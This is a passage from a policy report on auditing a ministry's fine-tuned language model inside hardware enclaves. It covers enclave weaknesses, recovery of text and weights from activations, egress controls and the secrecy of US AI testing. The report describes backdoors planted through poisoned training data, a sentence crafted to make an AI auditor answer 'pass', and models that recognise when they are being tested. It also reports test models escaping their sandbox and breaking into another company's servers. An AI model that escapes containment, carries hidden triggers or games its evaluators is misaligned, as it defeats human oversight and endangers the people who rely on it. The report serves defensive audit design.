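| Setup | Time without enclave | Time with enclave | Added by enclave | Same figure for GLM-5.1 |
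|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary operation | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Step-by-step mode, no hooks | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
| Step-by-step mode with hooks | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

The hooks themselves add very little time. Most of the slowdown comes from eager mode, which they require. In this mode, the main processor sends the GPU each instruction individually, and producing one token can take hundreds of them. The software normally records the whole sequence once and then replays it with a single instruction. But a replay skips the hooks, because they run on the main processor, so vllm-lens turns the recordings off.

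In an enclave, each instruction sent to the GPU has to cross an encrypted link. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, measured the delay on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Issuing one instruction took 7.4 microseconds without the enclave and 26 with it. If a token needs 1,000 instructions and none of the delays overlap with other work, the enclave adds about 19 milliseconds per token. It adds hardly any delay when the GPU replays a recorded sequence of instructions, and it doesn't slow the arithmetic inside the GPU.

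Most of the slowdown in such an audit comes from turning off the recordings, not from the enclave. In the table, turning them off makes the model about 3.5 times slower even on an unprotected machine. With the enclave and hooks as well, the model takes nearly five times as long as in ordinary operation. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest using step-by-step mode only for the layers the auditor wants to read, which would reduce both slowdowns, but they had not yet done this in their test.

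The overhead for other work varies too much for a single figure to be useful. Trask and colleagues put it at less than 5%, but they took that number from Nvidia rather than measuring it in their pilot. OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026), the programme of a November event, advertises 5 to 7% for a 744-billion-parameter model. That agrees with the figure for GLM-5.1 in ordinary operation and excludes the overhead from the hooks.

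Verma and Drean found that overhead ranged from about 1%, with software adapted to enclaves, to over 100%, when unadapted software handled only a few requests at once. An auditor who studies one transcript at a time would be closer to the second case. Some methods that normally speed up a model also slow it down in an enclave. Phala, another enclave vendor, found that a scheduling method that normally saves about 3 milliseconds per step adds about 4 in an enclave.

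Training in an enclave was 18 to 32% slower in Verma and Drean's tests, and fine-tuning with low-rank adapters slowed the most. At that rate, the activation-to-text tool that took a day and a half to train on 16 H100s would take about two days. But Verma and Drean used machines with eight GPUs, and Trask and colleagues still list enclaves that span many machines as future work.

An auditor can plan for slower chips, but the approval process may do more harm because interpretability work is exploratory. If a probe gives an odd result, the auditor will want to try another layer, write a new analysis or change an activation. Under Trask and colleagues' procedure, the developer has to approve every new piece of code, and each request reveals something about what the auditor is looking for. Approving a general set of tools in advance would help, if the auditor could then supply the choice of layer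 and the test texts as private data. The set would have to be broad enough to investigate unexpected results, and the developer would need to check that no combination of tools could reveal the weights.

### Whether enclaves are secure enough against states

The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI concludes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that enclaves are not secure enough to protect data against a hostile administrator who makes targeted, active attacks. It recommends them as an additional layer of defence, preferably on dedicated hardware. ANSSI distinguishes four kinds of attacker, and an audit of the ministry's model could face all of them.

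| Attacker | Example in the ministry's case | What the enclave offers |
|---|---|---|
| Another customer on the same machine | A stranger, if the audit runs in a public cloud | A useful extra barrier |
| A hostile administrator | A technician working for the ministry or cloud provider | Protection by design, but not enough against a targeted attack |
| Someone with physical access | The ministry itself, or a spy in the data centre | None promised by the chip makers |
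| The manufacturer or someone in its supply chain | A government that can put pressure on a chip supplier | None promised by the chip makers |

The last two rows describe attacks that states are good at. Chip makers exclude these attackers from their security claims, so a successful physical attack would not contradict those claims.

Researchers demonstrated several physical attacks on enclaves in 2025. The Hacker News (2025) reported in October on TEE.fail, which requires physical access to the server and equipment that costs less than $1,000. The researchers extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines with Intel and AMD processors. According to SecurityWeek, the stolen keys also compromise Nvidia's GPU enclaves, because an attacker can use them to run AI models without any protection. Two other physical attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared weeks earlier. SC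 Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue a fix for TEE.fail.

The attestation guarantee failed, and every other step depends on it. Someone with a stolen key can sign a report for an enclave that doesn't exist. If the ministry ran the machine, it could use a forged report to obtain the developer's weights. If the developer ran it, it could use one to see the auditor's tests and invent the result. In either case the signature would be valid, so the victim wouldn't notice the forgery.

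Enclaves have also failed to keep data secret. The Unmitigated Risk timeline lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted a model's weights. In 2026 researchers showed that a machine's operator could infer the prompts given to a language model inside an Intel enclave, and a double-blind evaluation is supposed to hide those prompts. ANSSI notes that chip makers do not claim to prevent some indirect attacks of this kind, and that researchers have regularly got around enclaves since the technology appeared about ten years ago.

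Some gaps can be exploited without a new attack. Verma and Drean point out that Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, does not encrypt the links between GPUs. The eight H200s in Pour Demain's test would therefore have exchanged their intermediate results unencrypted. Blackwell chips encrypt these links. The pilot with Gemini avoided the problem because it used only one GPU.

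ANSSI also found that cloud customers could not check the whole chain of software that starts a confidential virtual machine, the type of enclave used for large models. The provider often supplies the first layers and does not let customers inspect or replace them. There was also no profile for remotely used enclaves under Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products, so a ministry had no standard against which to certify its enclave.

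RAND, an American research organisation, defines five levels of security in its report on securing model weights. The top two are meant to resist capable attackers, including states, and for those levels RAND strongly recommends enclaves, according to Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs). Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that RAND requires the enclave to have protection against physical attacks, the key to the weights to be created and kept inside it, and someone to audit and sign its code in advance. The chips that ANSSI examined come with no promise of protection against physical attacks. RAND and ANSSI therefore disagree less than they appear to, since both would want the machine in a place that an attacker cannot enter.

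No government appears to have published a decision on whether enclaves are good enough for classified work. ANSSI's paper comes closest. It says that users with highly sensitive data must also consider whether they can trust the entire supply chain, and that enclaves alone don't meet the requirement on the reach of foreign law in France's standard for trusted cloud providers. On that view, a European ministry could not rely on an enclave to protect its intelligence reports in an American company's cloud from the American government.

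Better hardware may eventually change this. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks what the chip is doing. Any attempt to open the case would erase the secret keys. All sides would be able to inspect the design, and it would be strong enough to resist attacks by states. It is still a proposal, and Petrie and colleagues expect early versions may have to compromise on security.

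### Putting the enclave inside the secure room

For the ministry's model, an enclave makes most sense as an addition to the secure room. The room's walls and guards keep outsiders from physically reaching the machine, which the enclave cannot do. The enclave makes it harder for the ministry's staff and auditors to copy the developer's weights, which might persuade the developer to send in its original weights for comparison with the adapted model.

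The developer would still be sending its weights to a machine under the ministry's physical control, and TEE.fail showed how little such a host might need to spend on an attack. The developer and the ministry could reduce the risk by choosing the machine together, sealing its case and recording its processor's identity number, which appears in each attestation report. The developer would release its weights only to that processor. This would not stop an intelligence service determined to steal the weights, but it would make tampering harder to hide. A ministry that depends on the developer for future models also has a good reason not to steal them.

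Because the secure room's network is isolated, the enclave cannot reach the developer's key server, which is normally on the internet. The developer could install a small key server in the room and have a cleared employee look after it. Staff would also have to bring in the chip makers' certificates and updates by hand. If they fell behind, the key server might accept firmware with a known flaw.

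An enclave does not replace a clearance. If an uncleared auditor's program reads the intelligence reports inside the enclave, the result may contain classified information, so a reviewer has to examine it before the auditor can see it. Export control might be easier to satisfy. Under the Commerce Department's 2016 reasoning, a foreign auditor who received only approved results from the developer's unclassified model would probably not have received the weights. No court has tested that argument, and another letter like the one of June 2026 could override it by restricting use of the model itself.

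Whoever hosts the enclave can switch it off. Trask and colleagues describe this as the host's only special privilege, and it hardly matters in an ordinary commercial test. But when the enclave is in the ministry's secure room, the ministry can end an audit that is going badly, and encryption does nothing to prevent this. The auditor's contract has to address that risk, for example by requiring the enclave to send the inspector general a signed record of every start and stop.

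## Controlling what leaves the audit

An enclave or a secure room can keep the weights inside, but an audit is useless unless some output can leave. Egress control is the set of rules and software that determines which outputs may do so. It is difficult because most outputs of interpretability work are neither obviously secret nor obviously harmless. For example, a table of numbers that looks meaningless may contain an intelligence report.

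### How much data an audit produces

Suppose the ministry's model has 70 billion weights in 80 layers, and each layer passes on 8,192 values of two bytes each. For every token, the model then produces

80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 1,310,720 bytes

of activations, or about 1.3 megabytes. The weights fill 140 gigabytes, so the activations for about 107,000 tokens, the length of a novel, take up as much space as the model itself. A pass-or-fail verdict is one bit, and it would take more than a trillion verdicts to fill the same space.

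These sizes limit how much can leak, because a file can't hold more information than its length allows. If only one megabyte ever leaves the enclave, the full weights have not leaked. Below that limit, a file's size is a poor guide to what someone can recover from it. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 128,000 takes 17 bits, while one layer's activations for that token take up 131,072 bits. A filter could therefore discard most of the activations and still let someone recover the text.

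| Output | Size | What a recipient might recover |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail verdict | 1 bit | One fact, which may itself be secret |
| Accuracy, rounded to a whole percentage | Under 7 bits | How well the model represents a subject |
| A trained probe | 16 kilobytes | The layer's width and some idea of what the auditor was looking for |
| One layer's activations for a 1,000-token report | 16 megabytes | Most or all of the report |
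| All layers' activations for the same report | 1.3 gigabytes | The report, the number of layers and some information about the weights |

### Recovering the text from activations

In principle, activations identify the exact text that produced them. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard language models two different texts almost never produce the same activations, even at the last token alone. The exceptions require unusual weights, such as two tokens with identical embeddings. Billions of comparisons on six models found no matches.

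They also built an algorithm that recovers the text from one layer's activations at every position. It works because the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point. The attacker tries possible first tokens until one reproduces the first set of activations, keeps it, and moves on to the second token. With a vocabulary of 128,000, recovering a 1,000-token report would take at most 128 million trials, and gradients can reduce that number.

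Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran this algorithm on GPT-2, a small, old model, and it recovered all 100 test prompts at 0.65 seconds per token. Their own method was slower and recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly. Most of its errors were in common function words, and it almost perfectly recovered words that carry meaning. An attacker can also check the result without the original by running the recovered text through the model and comparing activations.

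Both methods need the weights, which an auditor outside the enclave does not have. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) showed that a dishonest safety auditor could reconstruct text from activations without them. The attacker ran other texts through the target model, recorded the activations and trained a second model to translate activations back into text. On a 70-billion-weight Llama model with 8,192 values per layer, reconstructions of long mental-health conversations scored about 91 out of 100 for matching tokens. The best score for programming prompts, which were less like the training texts, was about 60.

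An attacker would therefore want training texts that resemble intelligence reports. Published military analysis might be close enough, though Dong and colleagues did not test anything like it. A translator trained on Llama 3.1 worked nearly as well on Llama 3, so an attacker might be able to train one on the developer's commercial model and use it on activations from the ministry's version.

Releasing only one token's activations per report may still expose the text, since *Rep2Text* (2025) describes a method for decoding text from the last token's activations alone. The model's ordinary answers are safer to release. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) reports that no existing method could reliably recover the input from the output text or word probabilities alone. However, with access to the weights and partial knowledge of the output, the paper's own search method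 recovered six backdoor triggers from a poisoned model. A cleared auditor could use such a search to find a trigger, but so could a thief with a copy of the weights if the ministry published a description of what the backdoor makes the model do.

Sparse autoencoder results can leak classified text without any attack. Auditors illustrate a feature with passages that activate it, and if those passages come from intelligence reports, the evidence for the finding consists of classified quotations. An AI-written label is shorter but may still reveal a secret, such as the name of a shipyard that the ministry is watching. If the auditor removes both the passages and the label, the reader learns only that a numbered feature, such as 40,312, was active. The auditor could look for public texts that activate the same feature, but there may be none.

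### Recovering the weights

Nor is 107,000 tokens a safe limit for the weights. If an auditor could record both x and Wx for an 8,192 by 8,192 table of weights, 8,192 sufficiently different pairs, from about 6,000 words of text, would determine the whole table apart from rounding errors. But a million tokens of nearly identical text might add very little, because they would repeat the same equations.

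A real layer is much harder to solve than a single table, since it combines information from many tokens and applies functions that are not linear. Published attacks recover only parts of a model or need a lot of help:

- *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) used output scores to find a model's width and its final table of weights, but only in the form WG, where G is an unknown matrix. An auditor who could also read the activations entering that table could work out W itself.
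- *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) extracts one complete layer from chosen inputs and their outputs. The attacker has to know the layer's design, and the layer lacks the usual information about word order.
- *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) reconstructs simpler networks. Several stages of its attack use hidden activations, gradients and the true weights of earlier layers, so the paper calls this "assisted extraction".

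None of this comes close to copying an 80-layer model. But interpretability auditors ask for activations and gradients, and an attacker can keep recorded activations until the methods improve.

### RUSI's ratings of access and risk

The May 2026 RUSI taskforce report by Hurel and colleagues includes a matrix rating how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of security failure. A high rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that access. The table shows the ratings most relevant to outputs, with a dash where the matrix has none.

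| Access | Theft of the model | Learning how to rebuild it | Tampering | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | – | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | High |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | High |

Test data and results, in the last row of the matrix, are among the less dangerous kinds of access overall, but they have the same rating for accidental exposure as the model's internals. An auditor's report is short, people want to read it, and it may list the model's weaknesses.

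Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative. They based the ratings on published research, reported incidents and workshops that included staff from AI companies, and Google supported the project. The matrix covers only evaluation companies and independent researchers who examine closed models, and excludes government regulators and law enforcement. It mainly concerns risks to the developer. The ministry therefore can't use it to show the developer that a government auditor is safe, or to judge the risk to its own intelligence reports.

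### What each control costs the auditor

The most basic control is a fixed menu of permitted measurements. The auditor might be allowed to train a probe on any layer and receive its accuracy, but not the activations. This works well when the auditor knows what to test, but badly for finding surprises. Anthropic, for example, discovered from free-form descriptions of activations that a model mistook some English-speaking users for Russians, which few people would have thought to test for. A menu could also exclude steering, which Apollo Research (2026) argues outside evaluators need as part of white-box access, because models increasingly recognise tests, sometimes without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

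Aggregation releases averages or totals instead of individual results. It protects single reports only if the auditor can't compare overlapping groups. Suppose m₁₀₀₀ is the average activation over 1,000 reports and m₉₉₉ is the average after removing one of them. The missing report's activation is then

h = 1000 m₁₀₀₀ − 999 m₉₉₉

The egress software can prevent this by rounding heavily or refusing requests for groups that are nearly the same. The worse problem is that the control hides the rare exceptions that a backdoor audit looks for. If a trigger appears in one report out of 10,000, that report counts for only one ten-thousandth of the average.

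Added noise has a similar effect. The usual standard for it is differential privacy, which requires that adding or removing any one report changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. For a simple count, random noise with an average size of 1/ε is enough. With ε = 0.1, a count of the reports that activate a feature would typically be off by about 10, which hardly matters if the true number is 4,000 but hides a backdoor that affects three. The protection also weakens with use, because the values of ε add up. After 100 such counts the total is 10, which limits the change in probability only to a factor of about 22,000.

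Noise works even less well for raw activations. When Dong and colleagues set at least 70% of an activation's values to zero, the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell almost to the level of guessing, but the reconstructed texts were still similar in meaning to the originals. Adding enough noise to the model's input did stop the attack, but it also reduced the model to guessing. An egress filter could avoid harming the model's performance by altering only the auditor's copy of the activations. But noise strong enough to hide the text may also leave little for a probe to detect.

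An output budget limits the total number of bits that leave the audit. It protects the weights very well but does little to protect a short secret, since ten yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one agent from a list of 1,000. Every reported digit also has to count toward the budget, because a dishonest auditor could report an accuracy of 0.8731946 and hide part of a name in the last five digits. The software should therefore round the figure to 0.87. Under a tight budget, an honest auditor has to think hard before following a weak lead, because each disappointing answer uses up bits that might have gone to a better question.

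Human reviewers can catch a meaningful secret that a bit count would miss, but only in material they can read. The activations for one token in the example are 655,360 numbers, which would take a reviewer more than a week to read at one per second, nonstop. Human review therefore suits a two-page summary or a short program, though reviewing even these can be slow, as Trask and colleagues found in the Gemini pilot.

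Logging can deter a leak and help investigators afterwards, but it does not stop one. Hurel and colleagues recommend session logs and reviews of query patterns, among other measures. Anyone who reads those logs can also see what the auditor suspects. According to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), an evaluator's independence or results are hard to trust when the evaluator has no privacy from the model's owner. The ministry's auditor could encrypt the logs and give the key to the inspector general, who would open them only if someone alleged a leak.

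These controls hinder an audit most in its early stages, when the auditor is still exploring. The ministry can avoid much of this disruption by letting a cleared auditor work freely inside the secure room and controlling what that person takes out. The strict controls are then necessary only for uncleared specialists outside, who could send in a particular test and receive a rounded result.

### A design from 2026 and how much of it exists

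*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), combines several of these controls. Inside the enclave, a standard instrumentation interface performs the measurements the auditor requests. A second system, the governed egress pipeline, limits how much anyone could extract from the results. The paper also includes a formal threat model and three ways of dividing trust between the parties, intended to persuade more developers to take part.

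Engineers still had to build and test the interface, and the paper proposes a small pilot facility as the next step.

Pour Demain's enclave experiment with GLM-5.1 supplied some of the missing parts. The think tank's proposed menu has four operations: recording activations, steering, calculating gradients for the input, and tracing which model components handle each token. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that Pour Demain also demonstrated its access-control and governance layer. They give figures for speed but describe no attempt by a hostile auditor to get secrets past the controls. That test matters more than speed, because an auditor may be able to extract secrets by combining measurements that are harmless on their own, as the two averages above show.

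### An AI auditor in a box

A more radical approach is to let nobody read the results of the inspection. An "auditor in a box" is an AI model that reads both parties' secrets inside an enclave and reports only an answer whose form they agreed on beforehand. Arms inspectors use devices built on the same principle, called information barriers. The procedure has four steps:

1. Both parties sign a plan that lists the inputs, every program and prompt, and the permitted outputs.
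2. Each party checks the enclave's attestation and sends in its encrypted data.
3. An openly available language model reads the data and answers the questions in the plan.
4. A simple program releases the answer only if it has the agreed form, such as one bit.

A public prototype can already run example plans in a real enclave. The simple program cannot release a second bit even if the language model sends one, so the limit in step 4 doesn't depend on the model's honesty. The parties would also have to fix the time the answer appears, or the delay could carry information.

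The answer may still be wrong. The parties have to trust the model's judgement and the enclave, whose weaknesses against physical attack apply here too. In *AuditBench*, an AI agent with the best tools identified planted behaviours in just over half of its attempts. Suppose that one in ten models like the ministry's is disloyal, and that the box catches 55% of the disloyal ones and wrongly flags 5% of the loyal ones. A model that passes would still have a 5% chance of being disloyal, and a model that fails would have a 45% chance of being loyal. The parties receive only the one-bit answer, with no evidence to help them tell whether it is right.

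The box is also open to manipulation. Both parties need to inspect its language model, so they use one that anyone can download, which lets a cheat practise on an identical copy. A foreign service that feeds false reports to the ministry could include a sentence that reliably makes the model answer "pass". A secret model would be harder to practise on, but at least one party would have to trust it without inspecting it. The parties could instead use five models from different countries and release the majority's answer, so that a cheat would have to fool or control three of them. Using several models doesn't help if someone gives the box the wrong files. A fingerprint can confirm that the weights are correct, but it can't show that a collection of reports is complete.

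False alarms need an appeals process. The flagged party could submit further evidence for the box to check under rules that both parties had signed. This makes sense when the question is, for example, whether a company trained on a certain person's data, because a record may explain the mistake. It is much less useful against a charge of hidden loyalty, since no document can prove that a model has none. A guilty party could also keep changing its evidence until an appeal succeeded. A public log of failed appeals would expose that, but it would also let a little more information leave the box.

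For the ministry, the box is better suited to repeating a known test than to investigating the model in the first place. A cleared auditor could first explore the model and decide which checks matter. The box could then confirm each week that the model in service has the approved fingerprint and that the chosen probes still give normal results, releasing 52 bits a year. The auditor would have to return occasionally to see whether those checks were still the right ones.

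## Who is told the findings

Suppose the cleared auditor finds that the ministry's model is leaving certain facts out of its summaries. Officials then have to decide how highly to classify the finding, who may see it and what to tell everyone else.

### From the secure room to the reader

In the American system, the finding would go through four steps.

1. The auditor marks each paragraph with the level of the most sensitive fact in it, and the whole report with the highest of those levels. Agencies keep classification guides that list which facts are secret and at what level. The Federation of American Scientists counted more than 2,000 of these guides when Obama signed the current order. If the ministry's guide has no entry for flaws in a language model, a cautious auditor will copy the marking of the intelligence reports, and every finding will end up at the highest level.
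2. Any finding that quotes or paraphrases a compartmented report goes into that report's compartment. If the ministry suspects a saboteur on its own staff, it may also restrict the finding to a short list of named readers.
3. Someone writes a less classified summary, which US intelligence agencies call a tearline. It gives the substance without revealing sources or methods.
4. The ministry releases a version to each audience. The agencies that supplied the intelligence reports often keep control over who else may read material drawn from them, so they may have to agree, and a separate official has to approve anything that goes to an ally.

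In the invented case, the full finding might read like this:

> TOP SECRET, compartment LANTERN. The adapted model left arms shipments out of its summary for 61 of 64 test reports containing the phrase "seasonal dredging at Karsa", and for 2 of 64 otherwise identical reports without it. The developer's original model left them out for 3 of the reports with the phrase and 2 of those without. Copying in the layer 41 activations from the version without the phrase restored the shipments to the summary in 52 of the 61 cases. The phrase occurs in 212 training reports, all from source LANTERN. A model trained without those reports omitted the shipments in 3 of 64 cases. We are confident that the reports caused the flaw but do not know whether the source was aware of it. Analysts should recheck the 1,900 summaries issued since 4 May.

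The version for release might read like this:

> Auditors found that an AI system used to summarise documents could, in rare circumstances, omit relevant information. The operator has taken corrective action. The auditors found no evidence that the underlying commercial model was at fault.

The short version is true but would mislead most readers. "Rare circumstances" suggests an occasional malfunction, but anyone who can get the trigger phrase into a report can make the model hide an arms shipment. The table shows what else the short version leaves out.

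| In the full version | In the short version | Who needed the detail |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger phrase | "Rare circumstances" | Anyone who has to test a related model |
| 61 of 64 reports, compared with 2 of 64 | "Could omit" | Scientists judging the evidence |
| Arms shipments | "Relevant information" | The ally, which has to know which assessments to doubt |
| Reports from one source | Nothing | Other agencies that rely on the same source |
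| The result after retraining | "Corrective action" | Legislators asking whether the repair worked |
| The original model's results | "No evidence" | The developer's other customers |

The ministry could avoid some of this loss by publishing the figures of 61 and 2 without the phrase, since those figures reveal only how strong the effect was. It could not publish the number 212, because a source who had sent that many reports might recognise it. If the ministry said that retraining fixed the problem, the saboteur would learn that it had traced the flaw to its training data, so it might withhold that sentence until it had dealt with the source. It should also set a date to reconsider, or a delay meant to last a few months could become permanent.

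Different audiences could get different parts of the findings. The analysts need the list of 1,900 summaries but not the name of the source. Cleared engineers at the developer could read the test results with the intelligence removed. The ally could receive a list of the affected assessments, and a congressional committee could read the full version in a closed session. Each extra version takes time to write and clear, and a reader who obtained two could compare them and work out what the ministry had removed.

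### What compartments cost

In the example, the developer's model does not appear to be the source of the backdoor. But the developer's fine-tuning software might make it unusually easy to plant a backdoor with 212 documents, which would expose every customer who uses it. The developer is best placed to discover this, but the three released sentences give it no reason to look. The auditor could plant a similar backdoor in a public model, using invented reports and a harmless phrase, and give that model to the developer. The developer could then study the weakness without seeing any intelligence.

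Compartments can also split the evidence of a problem between two teams. The auditor knows that the suspicious reports came from LANTERN. A counter-intelligence officer may know that LANTERN recently met a foreign spy, but not that anyone trained a model on the reports. Neither is allowed to tell the other, and neither knows that the other has relevant information.

The physicist Richard Feynman later described a similar case from the Second World War, at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The plant's staff knew little about the bomb and were preparing to handle purified uranium dissolved in water just as they handled the unpurified kind. Army officers knew how much uranium a bomb needed and thought the plant would never hold a dangerous amount. They did not know that water slows neutrons, which makes a much smaller amount dangerous. A visiting physicist, Emilio Segrè, noticed the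 problem, and the Los Alamos laboratory then had to explain the physics to the plant. The ministry could reduce this risk by approving one technically competent officer for both compartments.

Outside scientists cannot correct mistakes in a report they have never seen. In 1993 the US government proposed an encryption chip called Clipper, with a secret cipher and a built-in way for police to read messages. Five outside experts studied the cipher under secrecy rules and found no significant weakness. A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, tested a device that used the same system and found that users could defeat the police access because the checksum protecting it was only 16 bits long. The experts' report had dealt with the cipher, and the flaw was in the procedure around it.

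There are still good arguments for compartments. After the attacks of September 2001, American agencies shared secrets more widely because they had failed to combine what they knew about the hijackers. In 2010 an army analyst, Chelsea Manning, copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables from a shared network, most of them unrelated to her work. If the ministry thinks someone on its staff helped to plant the backdoor, it is sensible to keep the list of readers short. Once the ministry knows who it was, the main reason for keeping the list so short is gone.

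### How the government decides about software flaws

American agencies already face a similar choice with ordinary software. An agency that discovers an unknown flaw in a commercial program can tell the maker, who will fix it for everybody, or keep the flaw secret and use it to break into foreign computers. The government decides through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017.

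The agency that found the flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA and recommends disclosing or withholding it. Other agencies, including the Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security departments, have five working days to object. If they cannot agree, an interagency board votes, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. The board considers how many people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it is for intelligence. If it decides to disclose the flaw, the software's maker should normally be told within seven working days. If it decides to withhold it, it reviews the decision every year.

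The government reported that it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten it had reviewed in earlier years, but it did not report how many it kept secret. A wrong decision to keep a flaw secret can do serious harm. According to former officials, the NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and warned the company only after somebody had stolen the tool that exploited it. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack used that tool to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals.

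The argument that other people seldom find the same flaw doesn't justify withholding a planted backdoor, because whoever planted it already knows about it. Defenders of withholding make that argument about flaws in general, and RAND researchers estimated in 2017 that outsiders discover about 5.7% of the flaws in a typical stockpile within a year. The ministry might still have a reason to wait before disclosing a backdoor, such as watching who uses the trigger phrase. An intelligence agency might also be tempted to keep a backdoor in a commercial model that foreign ministries use, so it would help to include the Commerce Department in the decision to argue for telling the developer.

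The charter predates large language models, but its definition of a vulnerability is broad enough to include a flaw in a model's weights. It also allows for agreements with companies or foreign partners that restrict disclosure, so a confidentiality clause in the ministry's contract could complicate the decision. A model is also harder to repair than ordinary software, which a company can often fix within days. The developer may have to retrain the model and test it again, leaving customers exposed for longer after the flaw becomes known.

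### What the US government withheld in 2026

No comparable board decides what the public may learn from the government's tests of AI models. In 2026 officials decided case by case, and they released less as the year went on. Findings from interpretability audits would probably go through the same offices, though as far as outsiders can tell, the tests were not such audits.

Until June, CAISI published some of its evaluations. Early that month, officials told it to pause public reports while the government carried out the new executive order on advanced models, though it could continue testing and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials and links the pause to growing concern that people could misuse models such as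 Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That is a serious reason, since a report on how well a model can attack computers also shows attackers which model to choose.

In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) criticizes the order for not requiring an unclassified summary for Congress and for giving no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. She accepts that a classified benchmark prevents adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect.

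On 26 June Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He supported the NSA's part in testing but asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He pointed out that CAISI's reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The pause therefore had a drawback even for officials who cared only about competition with China.

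In August the White House completed its framework for reviewing models before release. The June order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. An official told reporters that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* then reported that only participating companies would get the details, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a "trusted partner".

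A columnist at Semafor partly defended the government. He agreed that secret approval methods do not inspire confidence, but thought critics were wrong to suspect it of hiding something important, because the science of AI safety was too young for there to be much to hide. He thought the real value of early access was a head start in cyber attack and defence, which any government would want to keep private. If he is right about the science, though, publishing the safety part of the framework would do little harm.

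The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's text, participants, terms and legal authority, and expressly excludes the classified benchmark. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that several groups needed the documents within weeks, including state legislators about to vote on AI standards and independent evaluators who did not know what the government was testing for. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, adds that the administration had retaliated against AI companies before and should not expect blind trust.

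The complaint contrasts this secrecy with how OpenAI handled an accident. In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. By 26 August, OpenAI had published a 37-page report, and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had published their own analysis of about 1,300 agent transcripts. The case shows that detailed findings about a security failure can be published quickly, but it is less persuasive as a model for the ministry because OpenAI owned most of the information and had no intelligence sources to protect.

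On 9 September, 28 organisations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the left-leaning Center for American Progress, asked President Trump to publish the White House AI framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some portions, but warned that sharing it only with the largest companies would put smaller developers at a disadvantage.

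Protect Democracy and the government reached an agreement in September, but the government did not hand over the documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list of those records that came with the refusal.

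| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, internal deliberations and legal advice |
| A draft executive order from May, which the government cites for its legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

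The grounds for withholding are more convincing for some records than for others. The government says it drew the partners' names from confidential customer lists, and foreign hackers would also learn from a published list where to look for an unreleased model. Officials need to be able to ask lawyers for frank advice. But the framework is supposed to cover matters such as confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property, and it is hard to see why releasing each sentence about those would endanger the country. The law requires agencies to release any part they can reasonably separate from the secrets, and the government said there was no such part. As a result, outsiders still do not know whether the government's "access" includes the weights.

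The national security claim also conflicts with what the official said in August, because that exemption applies only to properly classified information. The official may have been mistaken, or someone may have classified the framework later. The classification order allows this even after a request arrives, but only document by document and with a senior official's involvement. The refusal letter says disclosure could cause "grave damage", a phrase that matches none of the order's three levels. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds as of 6 November.

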